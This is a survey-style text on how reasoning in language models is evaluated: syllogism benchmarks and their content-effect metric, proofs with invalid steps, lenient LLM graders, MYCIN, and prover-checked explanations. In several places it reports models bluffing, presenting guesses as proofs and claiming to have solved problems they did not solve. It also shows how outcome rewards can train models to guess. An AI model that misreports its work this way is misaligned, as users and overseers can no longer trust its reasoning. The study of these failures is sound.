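$$\text{CE} = \tfrac14\big(|A_{VB}-A_{VU}| + |A_{IB}-A_{IU}| + |A_{VB}-A_{IB}| + |A_{VU}-A_{IU}|\big)$$

A system that calls every believable argument valid and every unbelievable one invalid gets 100% in VB and IU and 0% in the other two groups, so its CE is 100, as intended. But a system that calls every argument invalid has a CE of 50, although content makes no difference to its answers. This is because two of the four gaps compare valid with invalid arguments, so they also reflect a preference for one verdict. A high CE alone therefore doesn't prove that believability affected a system's answers.

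The ranking combined CE with accuracy:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Acc}}{1+\ln(1+\text{CE})}$$

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with an accuracy of 95.29% and a CE of 3.21. The score is accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + CE), which gives 95.29 / 2.44, or roughly 39. The system ranked 19th of 35 on the English validity task.

They also showed that the score is extremely sensitive to single mistakes. The test set for this task had only 191 items, about 48 to a group. One wrong answer lowers the accuracy of its group by about 2.1 points, and since each group figures in two of the four gaps, CE becomes about 1.04. The score then drops from 100 to about 58. Chance alone produces a content effect as well, because an unbiased system won't make exactly the same number of mistakes in every group. For an unbiased system with accuracy a (as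 a fraction) and n items per group, Kartáč and colleagues derive an expected value of about

$$200\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{\pi n}}$$

At 98% accuracy this gives 2.3. By their analysis, only four of the submissions had a content effect that chance could not easily explain.

### Language models alone and with a logical parser

Many teams had a language model translate the English into a standard logical form, then used an ordinary program to decide whether the form was valid. Syllogisms suit this method unusually well because the program can look the form up in a list. Each of the three sentences is one of four types ("all", "no", "some" and "some … not"), and the shared term can appear in four arrangements, so there are 4³ × 4 = 256 forms, of which 24 are valid.

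Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, did this with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the translator and got everything right. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also reached a perfect score with a lookup of the 24 forms. Kartáč and colleagues used a much smaller translator, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, and a theorem prover in place of the list. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, let five combinations of model and prompt vote, and called in a logic solver named Z3 when the vote was three to two. The three teams that compared language models with and without such help reported these results for English validity:

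| Team | What gives the verdict | Accuracy (%) | CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muhamad and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash alone | 98.43 | 2.13 |
| | Lookup, after translation by Gemini | 100 | 0 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | Qwen3 4B alone | 84.17 | 14.67 |
| | Qwen3 4B, given its own logical formulas | 79.22 | 20.21 |
| | Theorem prover, given those formulas | 95.83 | 2.28 |
| Akinfaderin and Diallo | Vote of five language models | 93.4 | 3.39 |
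| | Vote, with Z3 deciding close cases | 94.3 | 2.85 |
| | Z3 alone, after translation | 74.7 | 26.28 |

Only Muhamad and colleagues' figures come from the competition's test set. Kartáč and colleagues measured theirs on 500 items from the training data, and Akinfaderin and Diallo measured theirs on all 960, so comparisons between teams are rough.

Gemini alone made about three mistakes in 191. (The paper describes four, but notes that the mistakes varied from run to run.) An unbiased system with the same accuracy would have an expected CE of about 2.0, and Gemini's was 2.13. Gemini may still have a small content effect that this test can't detect. The small Qwen3 model had a CE of 14.67, well above the 3.7 or so expected by chance.

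Qwen3 did even worse when it judged its own formulas, although the theorem prover did very well on them. So Qwen3 could translate the arguments much better than it could evaluate them. The formulas also didn't hide the content, because they used names such as "electronicdevice" for the terms. In *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by replacing real things in the training arguments with abstract placeholders. A language model with 7 billion parameters trained this way reached 96.34% without a solver. But training with symbols doesn't guarantee a high score. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes small models trained on a mixture of ordinary and symbolic language, and the best scored 27.80.

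Z3 alone has a CE of 26.28, even though a solver has no beliefs about penguins. Most of this CE reflects a lean towards "invalid" caused by translation errors, and not an effect of believability. Z3's verdicts were right for 97.6% of the invalid arguments but only 52.2% of the valid ones. Mistranslating a valid argument nearly always makes it invalid, while a mistranslated invalid argument usually stays invalid. The penguin syllogism, for example, said that penguins "belong to the class of birds". The translator treated "class of birds" and "birds" as different terms, which made the argument invalid.

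Believability may still affect the results through the translation. In the close votes, Z3 wrongly overrode the models 11 times, always by rejecting a valid argument. Eight of those arguments had unbelievable content, but 11 cases are too few to be sure.

A lookup table that correctly judges all 256 forms of syllogism is an awkward case for both standards. Its verdicts depend only on an argument's form, as the process standard requires. But someone else worked out which forms are valid, and the program can't judge an argument with a fourth term, let alone construct one. A claim that a system reasons reliably has to specify the range of arguments it covers, and 256 forms is a very small range.

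### Bias in the chain of thought

The evidence is mixed on whether writing out its working helps a model overcome the content effect. The Qwen3 model in the table is a reasoning model, so it had a CE of 14.67 even with a chain of thought. Kartáč and colleagues don't say how much of that came from believability and how much from a preference for one verdict.

Akinfaderin and Diallo compared four prompts. They gave Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, several worked examples of valid and invalid syllogisms, with and without step-by-step reasoning. One of the examples with reasoning warned about an argument that was believable but invalid. The model's CE was 10.11 with the reasoning and 3.83 without it. But a minimal prompt that only asked models to identify the logical structure before answering had the lowest average CE of the four, 5.24.

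These numbers come from a sample of 200 items, on which an unbiased model with similar accuracy would have a CE of 5 or 6, so the rise to 10.11 is only suggestive. Both teams graded only the verdicts, which is Level 0 on Nwadike and colleagues' scale, so we don't know what went wrong in the chains of thought. A model might have written an invalid step because it led to a believable conclusion, or written valid steps and then given a verdict that didn't follow from them.

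The competition is still better evidence about process than most Level 0 tests, because changing the content while keeping the form helps show what the verdicts depend on. Akinfaderin and Diallo cite work by Geonhee Kim and colleagues, who looked inside language models and found a mechanism for syllogisms that parts of the network encoding beliefs could interfere with. That would explain why models get most absurd syllogisms right but still make more mistakes on them than on others. It also suggests that meeting the process standard is a matter of degree, since a model can reach a conclusion partly because it follows from the premises and partly because it sounds true.

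### When formal and everyday judgements conflict

All of this assumes that there is one right answer to whether a syllogism is valid. Kartáč and colleagues went through the 31 errors that their system made on its validation and test items, and counted only six as clear mistakes. Ten came from wrong labels in the data. The other 15 came from disagreements about what the sentences mean or which rules of logic apply. One of those arguments was:

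- It is not true that any flower is a plant.
- All roses are flowers.
- Therefore some roses are not plants.

In ordinary English, the first line can mean either that *no* flower is a plant or that *not every* flower is a plant. The argument is valid on the first reading, provided there are roses, but invalid on the second, because the exceptions might all be tulips. The competition used the first reading and the system used the second.

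Even with the meaning settled, logicians disagree about some cases. In Aristotle's logic, "all unicorns have horns" implies that some unicorns have horns. In modern logic it doesn't, because the first sentence counts as true if there are no unicorns. The competition followed Aristotle, as would most people in conversation, since people who say "all" usually assume that the things they are talking about exist. Theorem provers follow modern logic, so Kartáč and colleagues and Akinfaderin and Diallo both had to add the assumption of existence by hand.

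In other cases, formal logic accepts arguments that people would reject. "Roses are red, therefore roses are red" is valid but useless as an argument. Contradictory premises formally imply any conclusion, because they cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. Muhamad and colleagues list such arguments as valid, while Akinfaderin and Diallo's program does not judge them and returns them to the language models. Conversely, the wet lawn is a good reason to believe that it rained, even though the inference is formally a fallacy.

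Which answer counts as logical depends on the question. Suppose a model is told that rain makes the grass wet and that the grass is wet. If someone asks whether it *must* have rained, the model should say no, because a sprinkler could also have wet the grass. If someone asks whether to take the washing in, they want practical advice, and the model should reason from the likely explanation, which is rain. When the question doesn't make clear which kind of reasoning is wanted, as with "valid" in a casual conversation, a good answer would say which sense it uses. Test designers have to choose a sense in advance and tell the system, or they will count a different interpretation as a failure of logic.

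That leaves models some freedom in how to read an argument, and they can misuse it as people do. A model that takes "it is not true that any flower is a plant" to mean "no flower is a plant" is following a reasonable rule. If it switches to "not every" whenever the stricter reading would lead to an absurd conclusion, it is choosing the reading to suit the conclusion. Researchers can check for this by using the same sentence pattern in arguments about different subjects and seeing whether the model's reading changes.

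## Correct answers with invalid steps

In the syllogism tests, models judged arguments written by someone else. When a model solves a mathematics problem, it writes its own argument, but most tests mark only the final answer. A correct answer is some evidence that the steps were valid, because mistakes usually lead to wrong numbers. The evidence is weak if the model could have reached the answer another way, such as by remembering it or spotting a pattern in a few small cases.

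An outcome reward has the same limitation, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a derivation that ends in the same number. Over many problems, the reward still favours valid reasoning wherever valid reasoning gets more answers right, but on hard problems valid reasoning may not do so. Suppose a model produces sixteen outputs for a problem. Eight guess the answer from small cases, and seven of those are right. The other eight attempt a real derivation, and five of those are right. Twelve outputs are correct, as in the triangle example, so each correct output again gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The guesses average +0.29 and the derivations −0.29, so training makes the model guess more often.

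In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models problems that require a proof. The models often checked a few small numbers and then asserted that the pattern always holds. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that every even number solves one of the problems but gave its final answer as just 2, apparently because its training had taught it to end with a single boxed number.

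### Guesses presented as proofs

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for such guesses in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very hard North American math competition for undergraduates. They chose 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only the solutions with the right answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then answered eight questions about each step, including whether it made an obviously invalid deduction, whether the final answer relied on it, and whether the error was acknowledged anywhere in the solution. The researchers reviewed by hand every solution that met all the criteria for a shortcut.

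One of the problems asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. Only n = 1 works. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1 and tried a single combination for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. But n = 2 alone has infinitely many combinations to rule out. One proof for n = 2 uses remainders after division by 3 to show that a, b and c must all be multiples of 3. Dividing them by 3 would give a smaller solution, and repeating the argument would give ever smaller ones, which is impossible with positive whole numbers. The model's solution contains no such argument. On another problem, the same model calculated the infinite sum 2 + 4 + 8 + … as −2 and still reached the right answer, 17/21.

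The table gives the share of correct answers that relied on at least one confirmed shortcut. The last column shows how many correct solutions a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged.

| Model | Type | Right answers (of 215) | Confirmed shortcut (%) | Flagged by newer judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ordinary | 69 | 18.84 | 34.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | reasoning | 114 | 4.39 | 22.8 |
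| DeepSeek V3 | ordinary | 81 | 3.70 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | reasoning | 172 | 1.16 | 9.9 |
| Qwen 72B | ordinary | 41 | 8.70 | 43.1 |
| QwQ 32B | reasoning | 115 | 2.44 | 16.5 |

The confirmed rates for the last two models are probably wrong. Another table in the paper lists ten confirmed cases for Qwen 72B and one for QwQ. Ten is 8.70% of 115 and one is 2.44% of 41, so somebody seems to have swapped the two totals. With the right totals, the rates would be about 24% for Qwen 72B and 1% for QwQ.

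The two judges agreed on 98.3% of steps, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all steps are valid, and the newer judge flagged many more solutions. Arcuschin and colleagues treat their confirmed rates as a lower bound, which seems right. Both judges found more shortcuts in the ordinary models than in the reasoning models, so outcome reward can't be the only cause. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

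Claude could usually recognise its own shortcuts afterwards. In separate conversations, the ordinary version called 17 of its 21 confirmed bad steps clearly illogical, but only 88 of its other 1,240 steps. This overstates its ability somewhat, since the thinking version of the same model helped pick out the 21. Qwen 72B recognised only 3 of its 14 confirmed bad steps.

Arcuschin and colleagues also had Claude make two more attempts at each of the 13 problems on which it had taken a shortcut. Of the 26 new solutions, 17 contained a shortcut. Only five of those 17 reached the right answer, compared with eight of the other nine. Checking the answers would therefore have caught most of the solutions with shortcuts, but training with an outcome reward would have rewarded the other five.

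### Silent corrections

In the version of the triangle solution that says "So c = 16" and then adds 5, 12 and 13, the model replaces the wrong hypotenuse with the right one without comment. If it had written "wait, 16 is wrong, the root of 169 is 13", this would be an ordinary correction. As written, the reader can't tell where the 13 came from. The model may have recalled the answer to a familiar problem, or it may have worked out the root again from c² = 169 in line 3, which was still available when it wrote line 5.

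A silent correction damages the argument less than Claude's false claim to have examined the constraints. A reader who crosses out line 4 still has c² = 169, followed by a sum that uses 13, and can easily fill the gap. Crossing out the bad step in the Putnam solution leaves no argument for n ≥ 2.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for silent corrections in five ordinary models. A judge model flagged at most 0.12% of the correct solutions to grade-school word problems and at most about 2% of those to harder math and physics problems. In one word problem, Bernadette has to reach a film premiere five minutes before Wayne. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that Bernadette must leave 9 minutes before Wayne arrives. In the next step it got 9 minutes again but correctly concluded, without noting the earlier error, that she must leave 21 minutes before he arrives. The researchers attributed the cases mostly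 to contamination, meaning that the models had probably seen the problems and answers in training. They count this part of the study as a negative result.

### Marking whole proofs

Luck matters less in a contest that requires proofs, because examiners read the steps. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has six proof problems, worth seven points each. Petrov and colleagues gave the 2025 problems to reasoning models within hours of the problems' release, and two experts marked every solution. The best of the eleven models eventually tested, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven models averaged 2 or less. The most common errors were in logic, not arithmetic. OpenAI's o3-mini often skipped an essential step by calling it "trivial". The models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem.

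The models were also poor at marking solutions. Petrov and colleagues gave three models a marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of marking. o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points on average, while the experts had given them 0.9. A newer model, o4-mini, gave marks closer to the experts' but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models.

Scores then rose quickly. Google DeepMind earned 35 of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The forum post *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that graders found most of the solutions easy to follow. It also quotes a reader who found one of OpenAI's proofs "impenetrable", so a high score doesn't guarantee a readable proof. GPT-5.4 scored 95.24%, or about 40 points, on the 2026 USAMO, according to Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026*. Claude Fable 5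 then solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO in tests described in the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026).

Those tests used a stricter standard than the USAMO's partial credit. A proof earned seven points only if it was complete, and zero if any necessary step was unproved. A model that had not written the proof audited it, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. The model did most of the reading because expert marking is slow and expensive, as *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) points out.

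Whether models are now good enough for this work depends on what they have to decide. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average marks for 14 models correlated with human marks at 0.96 and 0.93 on two sets of problems. But errors on individual proofs can cancel out in an average, and the paper recommends using the grader alongside human checks. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) found that models reliably flag wrong solutions but misjudge partial credit.

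*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as graders of 48 solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems, created by planting errors in correct proofs. Two experts gave the same mark to only 58% of the solutions, but were within a point of each other on 85%. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale that corrects for chance and penalises large differences more than small ones. No model agreed with the expert marks that well. Ospanov and colleagues improved agreement by 26.4% over an earlier automatic grader by having a model argue for every possible score from 0 to 7 and then judge repeatedly which case was fairest.

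### Strong solvers as graders

A planted error in an olympiad proof may be hard to find. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, planted errors that ought to be easy, mostly in solutions to school-level problems, and left the right answers in place. They used four kinds of flaw, which would look like this in the triangle solution:

- *Missing premises:* the question no longer gives the 12 cm leg, but the solution uses it anyway.
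- *Shuffled reasoning:* the steps are in random order, so the sum might come before the hypotenuse.
- *Missing reasoning:* the solution goes straight from "the hypotenuse is still missing" to "5 + 12 + 13 = 30".
- *Circular reasoning:* the solution announces in learned language that the perimeter must be 30 because 30 is the only value it could have.

The dataset has 1,001 of these solutions, with 228 to 259 for each flaw. Two control sets have 861 solutions each, one with flawless reasoning and right answers, the other with flawed reasoning and wrong answers. Models graded every solution from 0 to 3, with six graded examples to guide them. A grade counted as correct if it was 3 for a flawless solution or below 3 for a flawed one.

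All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems themselves. They correctly graded at least 90.5% of the flawless solutions and at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. But when flawed solutions had right answers, OpenAI's o1 graded 25.2% correctly, GPT-5 51.6%, DeepSeek-R1 53.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9%. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 83.4%.

In one problem, a boy has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and declares that there are 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. In its evaluation, it wrote out the equation t + 2t = 60 and credited the student with equivalent reasoning. This took charitable repair of an argument too far, because the grader supplied the whole derivation.

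Sun and colleagues gave similar tasks to 195 American adults, each of whom solved three problems and graded nine solutions. The participants solved 80.8% of their problems. They correctly graded 83.1% of the flawless solutions, 80.3% of those with wrong answers, and 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers. That last score is 6.3 points below their solving score, a far smaller drop than the models'.

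The comparison slightly favors people, because their problems all came from the easier, grade-school part of the material, where the models also did better. People were also stricter, and marked down about 17% of the flawless solutions. A grader who marks everything down would catch every flaw, so it is fairer to average the scores on flawless solutions and on flawed ones with right answers. That average is about 79% for people, between 71% and 74% for GPT-5, and at least 87% for Claude Fable 5. The best model graded better than people did, even though its accuracy dropped more than theirs from solving to grading.

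### Which steps may a solution skip?

Some of the failures may be disagreements about marking conventions. In another problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. The flawed solution gives 60 − 20 = 40 miles left after the first stop, then gives the answer as 25 miles without showing that 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek-R1 identified the omission, called it minor and gave full marks, as a lenient teacher might. The written instructions list "logical leaps" as an error, but none of the six graded examples shows a missing step.

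People were close to chance on missing steps too. If the four flaws were equally common among their items, a score of about 50% on missing steps would mean that they averaged about 83% on the other three, matching their accuracy at solving. Missing steps may therefore account for all of people's difficulty.

The same can't be true of the models. The nine models mostly recognised circular reasoning, many had trouble with shuffled steps, and all did badly on missing ones. Sun and colleagues give exact figures by flaw for three models that anyone can download:

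| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-235B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7 | 88.3 | 100.0 |
| Missing premises | 68.2 | 63.0 | 73.2 |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8 | 17.2 | 50.0 |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1 | 13.7 | 37.5 |

Weighted by the number of solutions in the dataset, these figures average about 57%, 46% and 66%. Excluding the missing steps raises the averages only to about 61%, 56% and 74%. An instruction to reject any solution with logical gaps did not solve the problem either.

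Leniency is harder to justify for shuffled steps. The order of the lines doesn't affect whether the premises entail the conclusion, but step validity requires each step to follow from the question and *earlier* steps. The six examples shown to the graders also included a shuffled solution with a grade of 1. GPT-5.4 called the order of one solution "not ideal" but still gave it a 3. Leniency is even harder to justify when a premise is missing, because the conclusion then doesn't follow from the question. The three models in the table failed to detect roughly a third of missing premises.

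### Looking inside the grader

Sun and colleagues suspect an answer confirmation bias, in which a correct answer makes the model lenient about the steps. In their written evaluations, the models often solved the problem and compared answers before checking the student's reasoning. But a written evaluation may not describe what determined the grade, so the researchers also examined activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing text.

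The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations, to tell whether a solution was valid. It used the activations at the solution's last token, before the model wrote its evaluation. The training examples were flawless solutions that the model had accepted and flawed ones that it had rejected. On new examples of these two kinds, the best probe for GPT-oss-20B was right about 89% of the time. On flawed solutions that the model had *accepted*, its accuracy fell below 50%.

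Sun and colleagues conclude that the right answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of invalid reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the probe detected whether the model was about to accept a solution. This would have worked on the probe's training examples, where the model had accepted every valid solution and rejected every invalid one. When the model accepted a flawed solution, such a probe would usually misclassify it as valid.

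Another probe, whose training included examples of all three kinds, still did little better than chance on the accepted flawed solutions, but its results differed by type of flaw. For GPT-oss-20B, it identified 84.0% of the shuffled solutions as invalid, while the model's own grades were right for only 22.8%. So the activations held information about the order of the steps that the model didn't use in its grade. The probe may have picked up something superficial, though, for instance that a shuffled solution doesn't usually end with a concluding step. For missing premises, the probe did no better than the model, which suggests that the model hadn't detected the gap.

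To test whether the final answer affects the grade, the researchers used patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another to see how the output changes. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and made copies in which the final answer was one too high. Then they ran the model on the original text but inserted the activations that the wrong answer had produced in the copy. The table shows how often this changed the verdict from correct to incorrect and, for comparison, how often changing the answer in the text did.

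| Model | Answer changed in the text (%) | Patched in all layers (%) | Patched in one layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8 | 55.6 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5 | 80.5 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | 52.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3 | 85.6 | 44.1 |

The experiment shows that the answer influences the verdict. It is weaker evidence that a right answer stops models from noticing bad steps, because a wrong answer is a good reason to reject a solution regardless of its steps. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-oss-20B first accepted a circular simplification of an algebraic expression. After patching, it rejected the solution because the student had written 22a⁵ instead of 21a⁵, but it still didn't object to the circular reasoning. A better test would remove the final answer and ask the model to grade only the steps.

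Telling a model the right answer seems to make little difference to how well it finds bad steps in a solution. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four models look for bad steps with and without the correct answer in the prompt, and found no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. If there is a confirmation bias, it probably depends on seeing a solution that ends in the right answer.

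Sun and colleagues also tested four models built specifically for judging, three of which check solutions step by step. The four scored between 41.6% and 67.8% on the flawed solutions with right answers. The researchers suspect the training labels are partly responsible for these scores. To avoid marking steps by hand, developers often have a language model continue a solution from a given step several times, and label the step by how often the continuation reaches the right answer. If the model changes an incorrect hypotenuse of 16 back to 13 without comment, the step with the error gets a good label.

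## Reasoning checked by machine

A language model grading a solution can miss bad steps because the final answer is right. A program that applies fixed rules of logic checks every step the same way, whatever the answer and however long the proof. But it can only check proofs written in its own language, and a proof that passes may still be almost impossible to read.

### MYCIN's rules

Programs that reason by explicit rules are much older than language models. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and antibiotics, using hundreds of if-then rules that its developers had worked out with medical experts. It could also explain itself. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected people to accept a program's advice more readily if the program could explain it.

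When MYCIN asked a question, the user could type WHY. In one consultation it asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. By typing WHY three times, the user got three rules, here shortened:

- If the patient is not a compromised host, the patient is not immunosuppressed.
- If the patient is not immunosuppressed, the patient has not received corticosteroids.
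- If the patient has bacterial meningitis and is receiving corticosteroids, and there is only circumstantial evidence of the cause, then the cause may be E. coli or one of two other bacteria.

MYCIN's explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful because the program used the same rules for inference and explanation. When a user asked WHY, it printed the rule that had led to its question.

William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that the rules explained surprisingly little. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, discusses a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN's rules did not mention bones or teeth, so the program could report that it had applied the rule but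 not why the rule was right. Physicians often couldn't justify the rules they followed either. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that in 1975 he knew every word of the tetracycline rule but still didn't understand why it was correct.

MYCIN's rules were the premises of its arguments. It showed how its advice followed from them but gave no reason to believe them. A doctor needs that reason when considering an exception. If tetracycline were the only drug that could save a child's life, the doctor would want to know that the rule against giving it to young children was there because it discolours their teeth.

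The printed rules also left out part of the process. MYCIN tried its rules in numerical order, which was just the order in which they had been entered. It might therefore ask about alcoholism before steroids for no medical reason, and it couldn't explain the order. Some conditions only prevented silly questions. One rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic, and its age condition kept the program from asking about a child's drinking. A student who read the rule might mistake the patient's age for medical evidence.

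Adding justifications wouldn't necessarily have made the explanations true. Medical students used to learn that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Research has discredited this explanation, but Clancey notes that it still helps students remember a correct rule. By 1993, Clancey saw a justification less as objective proof than as a record of why the designers chose a rule and what was wrong with the previous one.

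### From sentences to a proof

A language model has no list of rules to print, but researchers can have it write an explanation in English, translate that into logic, and pass the result to a prover, a program that searches for a proof. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system and tests it on human-written explanations from e-SNLI, QASC and WorldTree, the collections in which most explanations had turned out to be invalid.

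The first step is formalisation, the translation of ordinary sentences into a logical language. The language model identifies the subject, verb and object of each sentence and then writes a formula. "The father and son kicked the ball" becomes

$$\exists x\,y\,z\,e\;\big(\text{Father}(x) \land \text{Son}(y) \land \text{Ball}(z) \land \text{Kicked}(e) \land \text{Agent}(e,x) \land \text{Agent}(e,y) \land \text{Patient}(e,z)\big)$$

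Here ∃ means "there is", and e is the event of kicking, which has two agents and one thing kicked.

The system then checks the formulas for three kinds of mistakes. Isabelle, the proof checker, reports syntax errors such as missing brackets, and the language model gets up to five attempts to correct them. Contradictions are more dangerous, because contradictory premises entail every conclusion. To find them, the system replaces the conclusion with "false" and runs the provers on it. If they find a proof, the premises contradict each other and the model has to revise them. If they fail, the premises are probably consistent, though a prover can miss a contradiction that is hard to find. The last kind of mistake concerns quantifiers, words such as "all" and "some". A formula may state that all animals are mammals, and a prover will use it like any other premise, so the system prompts the language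 model to check the quantifiers against general knowledge about the world.

Next, Isabelle calls several automated provers. If one of them finds a proof, the explanation counts as valid, and the system removes any sentences the proof doesn't use. If they all fail, the language model writes an outline of a proof and the provers try each step separately. To help with the outline, an algebra program works out what the explanation's statements together imply. From "if it rains, the grass is wet" and "if the grass is wet, the children can't play outside", it derives that the children can't play outside if it rains. If a step fails, the system returns it to the language model, which revises the explanation and starts again.

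One explanation from QASC was meant to show that some viruses have a coating of phospholipids, a kind of fat. Its two facts were that some viruses have an envelope of phospholipids and proteins, and that proteins are sometimes coats of a virus. The provers found no proof because nothing connected envelopes with coatings. After the language model added that an envelope can be considered a type of coating and that phospholipids are part of some viruses' envelopes, the provers found a proof.

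Quan and colleagues tested 100 explanations from each collection, with at most ten rounds of repair. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V3, the most successful of their four language models, and compares them with those of an older system that lacked most of the checks.

| Collection | Valid before repair (%) | Valid after repair (%) | After repair by the older system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
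| e-SNLI | 41 | 95 | 69 |
| QASC | 17 | 90 | 38 |
| WorldTree | 7 | 73 | 31 |

Much of the improvement came from telling the model which step had failed. When the system reported only that there was no proof, the WorldTree result fell from 73% to 41%.

The figures before repair are lower than those Valentino and colleagues got by hand, especially for WorldTree, where they judged about 39% of the explanations valid. The samples differed, but translation probably explains part of the gap. WorldTree explanations are long, and one badly translated sentence can break a proof. Human annotators could also read a sentence charitably.

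The figures after repair measure how often the system could find any set of premises that entails the conclusion, whether or not those premises are true. Even the argument about roses and violets would pass once the model added the all-purpose premise, so a reader still has to judge each premise the model adds.

All four language models date from 2024. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) extended the system to other kinds of logic but still used GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model, so neither set of results shows how well current models would do.

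### What the prover certifies

A prover certifies that one formula follows from others, but it cannot check whether the formulas mean the same as the original sentences, because it has no access to those sentences.

Suppose that a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, and someone explains that they are outside because "a man and woman are at the park". Quan and colleagues' system translated this explanation into a formula meaning "there are a man, a woman and a park, and the man and woman are at the park". An English reader assumes that these are the people on the bench, but the formula would also be true if they were two other people in a different park. In this case the proof failed, so the system at least detected that something was missing.

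A translation that is too strong does more harm, because the proof still succeeds and the error can go unnoticed. Leaving out the quantifier check hardly changed DeepSeek-V3's success rates in completing proofs, which became 96%, 93% and 70%. But when Quan and colleagues inspected a sample of the formulas by hand, they found quantifier errors in 16%, 35% and 38% of them, more than with the check in place.

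They also had a program turn the formulas back into English and measured how similar the result was to the original. (They use "faithful" in another sense, for a translation that keeps a sentence's meaning.) The method is crude. For "The boy is inside of the building", a complete formula scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 means identical, and a formula that left out the building still scored 0.81.

Whether an explanation passes may also depend on the logic used to check it. If you are obliged to submit an assignment, you are presumably permitted to submit it, but in first-order logic this doesn't follow unless somebody adds it as a premise. Farjami and colleagues compared first-order logic with logics made for reasoning about duties, including KD, which has this principle built in. On 103 arguments, many of them from medical ethics, GPT-4o produced a valid explanation in 77.67% of cases with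 KD, the best result for any combination of model and logic. First-order logic worked best for everyday common sense.

### Rewarding verified steps

Developers can use a program that checks reasoning steps to train a model. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, did this with a method called PRoSFI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with 7 billion parameters, on 769 artificial logic problems. In one problem, Hattie has moral courage, everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles, and Hattie gains the community's respect if she stands up for hers. The model has to decide whether the statement "Hattie does not gain the community's respect" is true.

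The model first reasons in English. It then writes a structured list of its steps, giving for each one the conclusion as a formula, the premises and earlier steps it depends on, and the rule of logic it uses. A prover checks each entry, and the output earns one of four rewards:

- 1.0 if the answer is right and the prover verifies every step
- 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails
- 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is correct
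- 0 if the format is wrong or the output fails in some other way

Training used the same advantage formula as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, with eight outputs per problem. Suppose all eight outputs have the right answer but the prover verifies only two. Under an outcome reward, all eight get 1, so their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With PRoSFI's rewards, the mean reward is 0.475 and the standard deviation is about 0.30, so the two verified outputs get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58.

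Chen and colleagues compared this with an outcome reward and with a version in which the model had to write complete proofs in Lean. They called an output "sound" if its answer was right and its reasoning valid, and used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to judge soundness. The hard problems resembled those in training, and the extra set was harder still.

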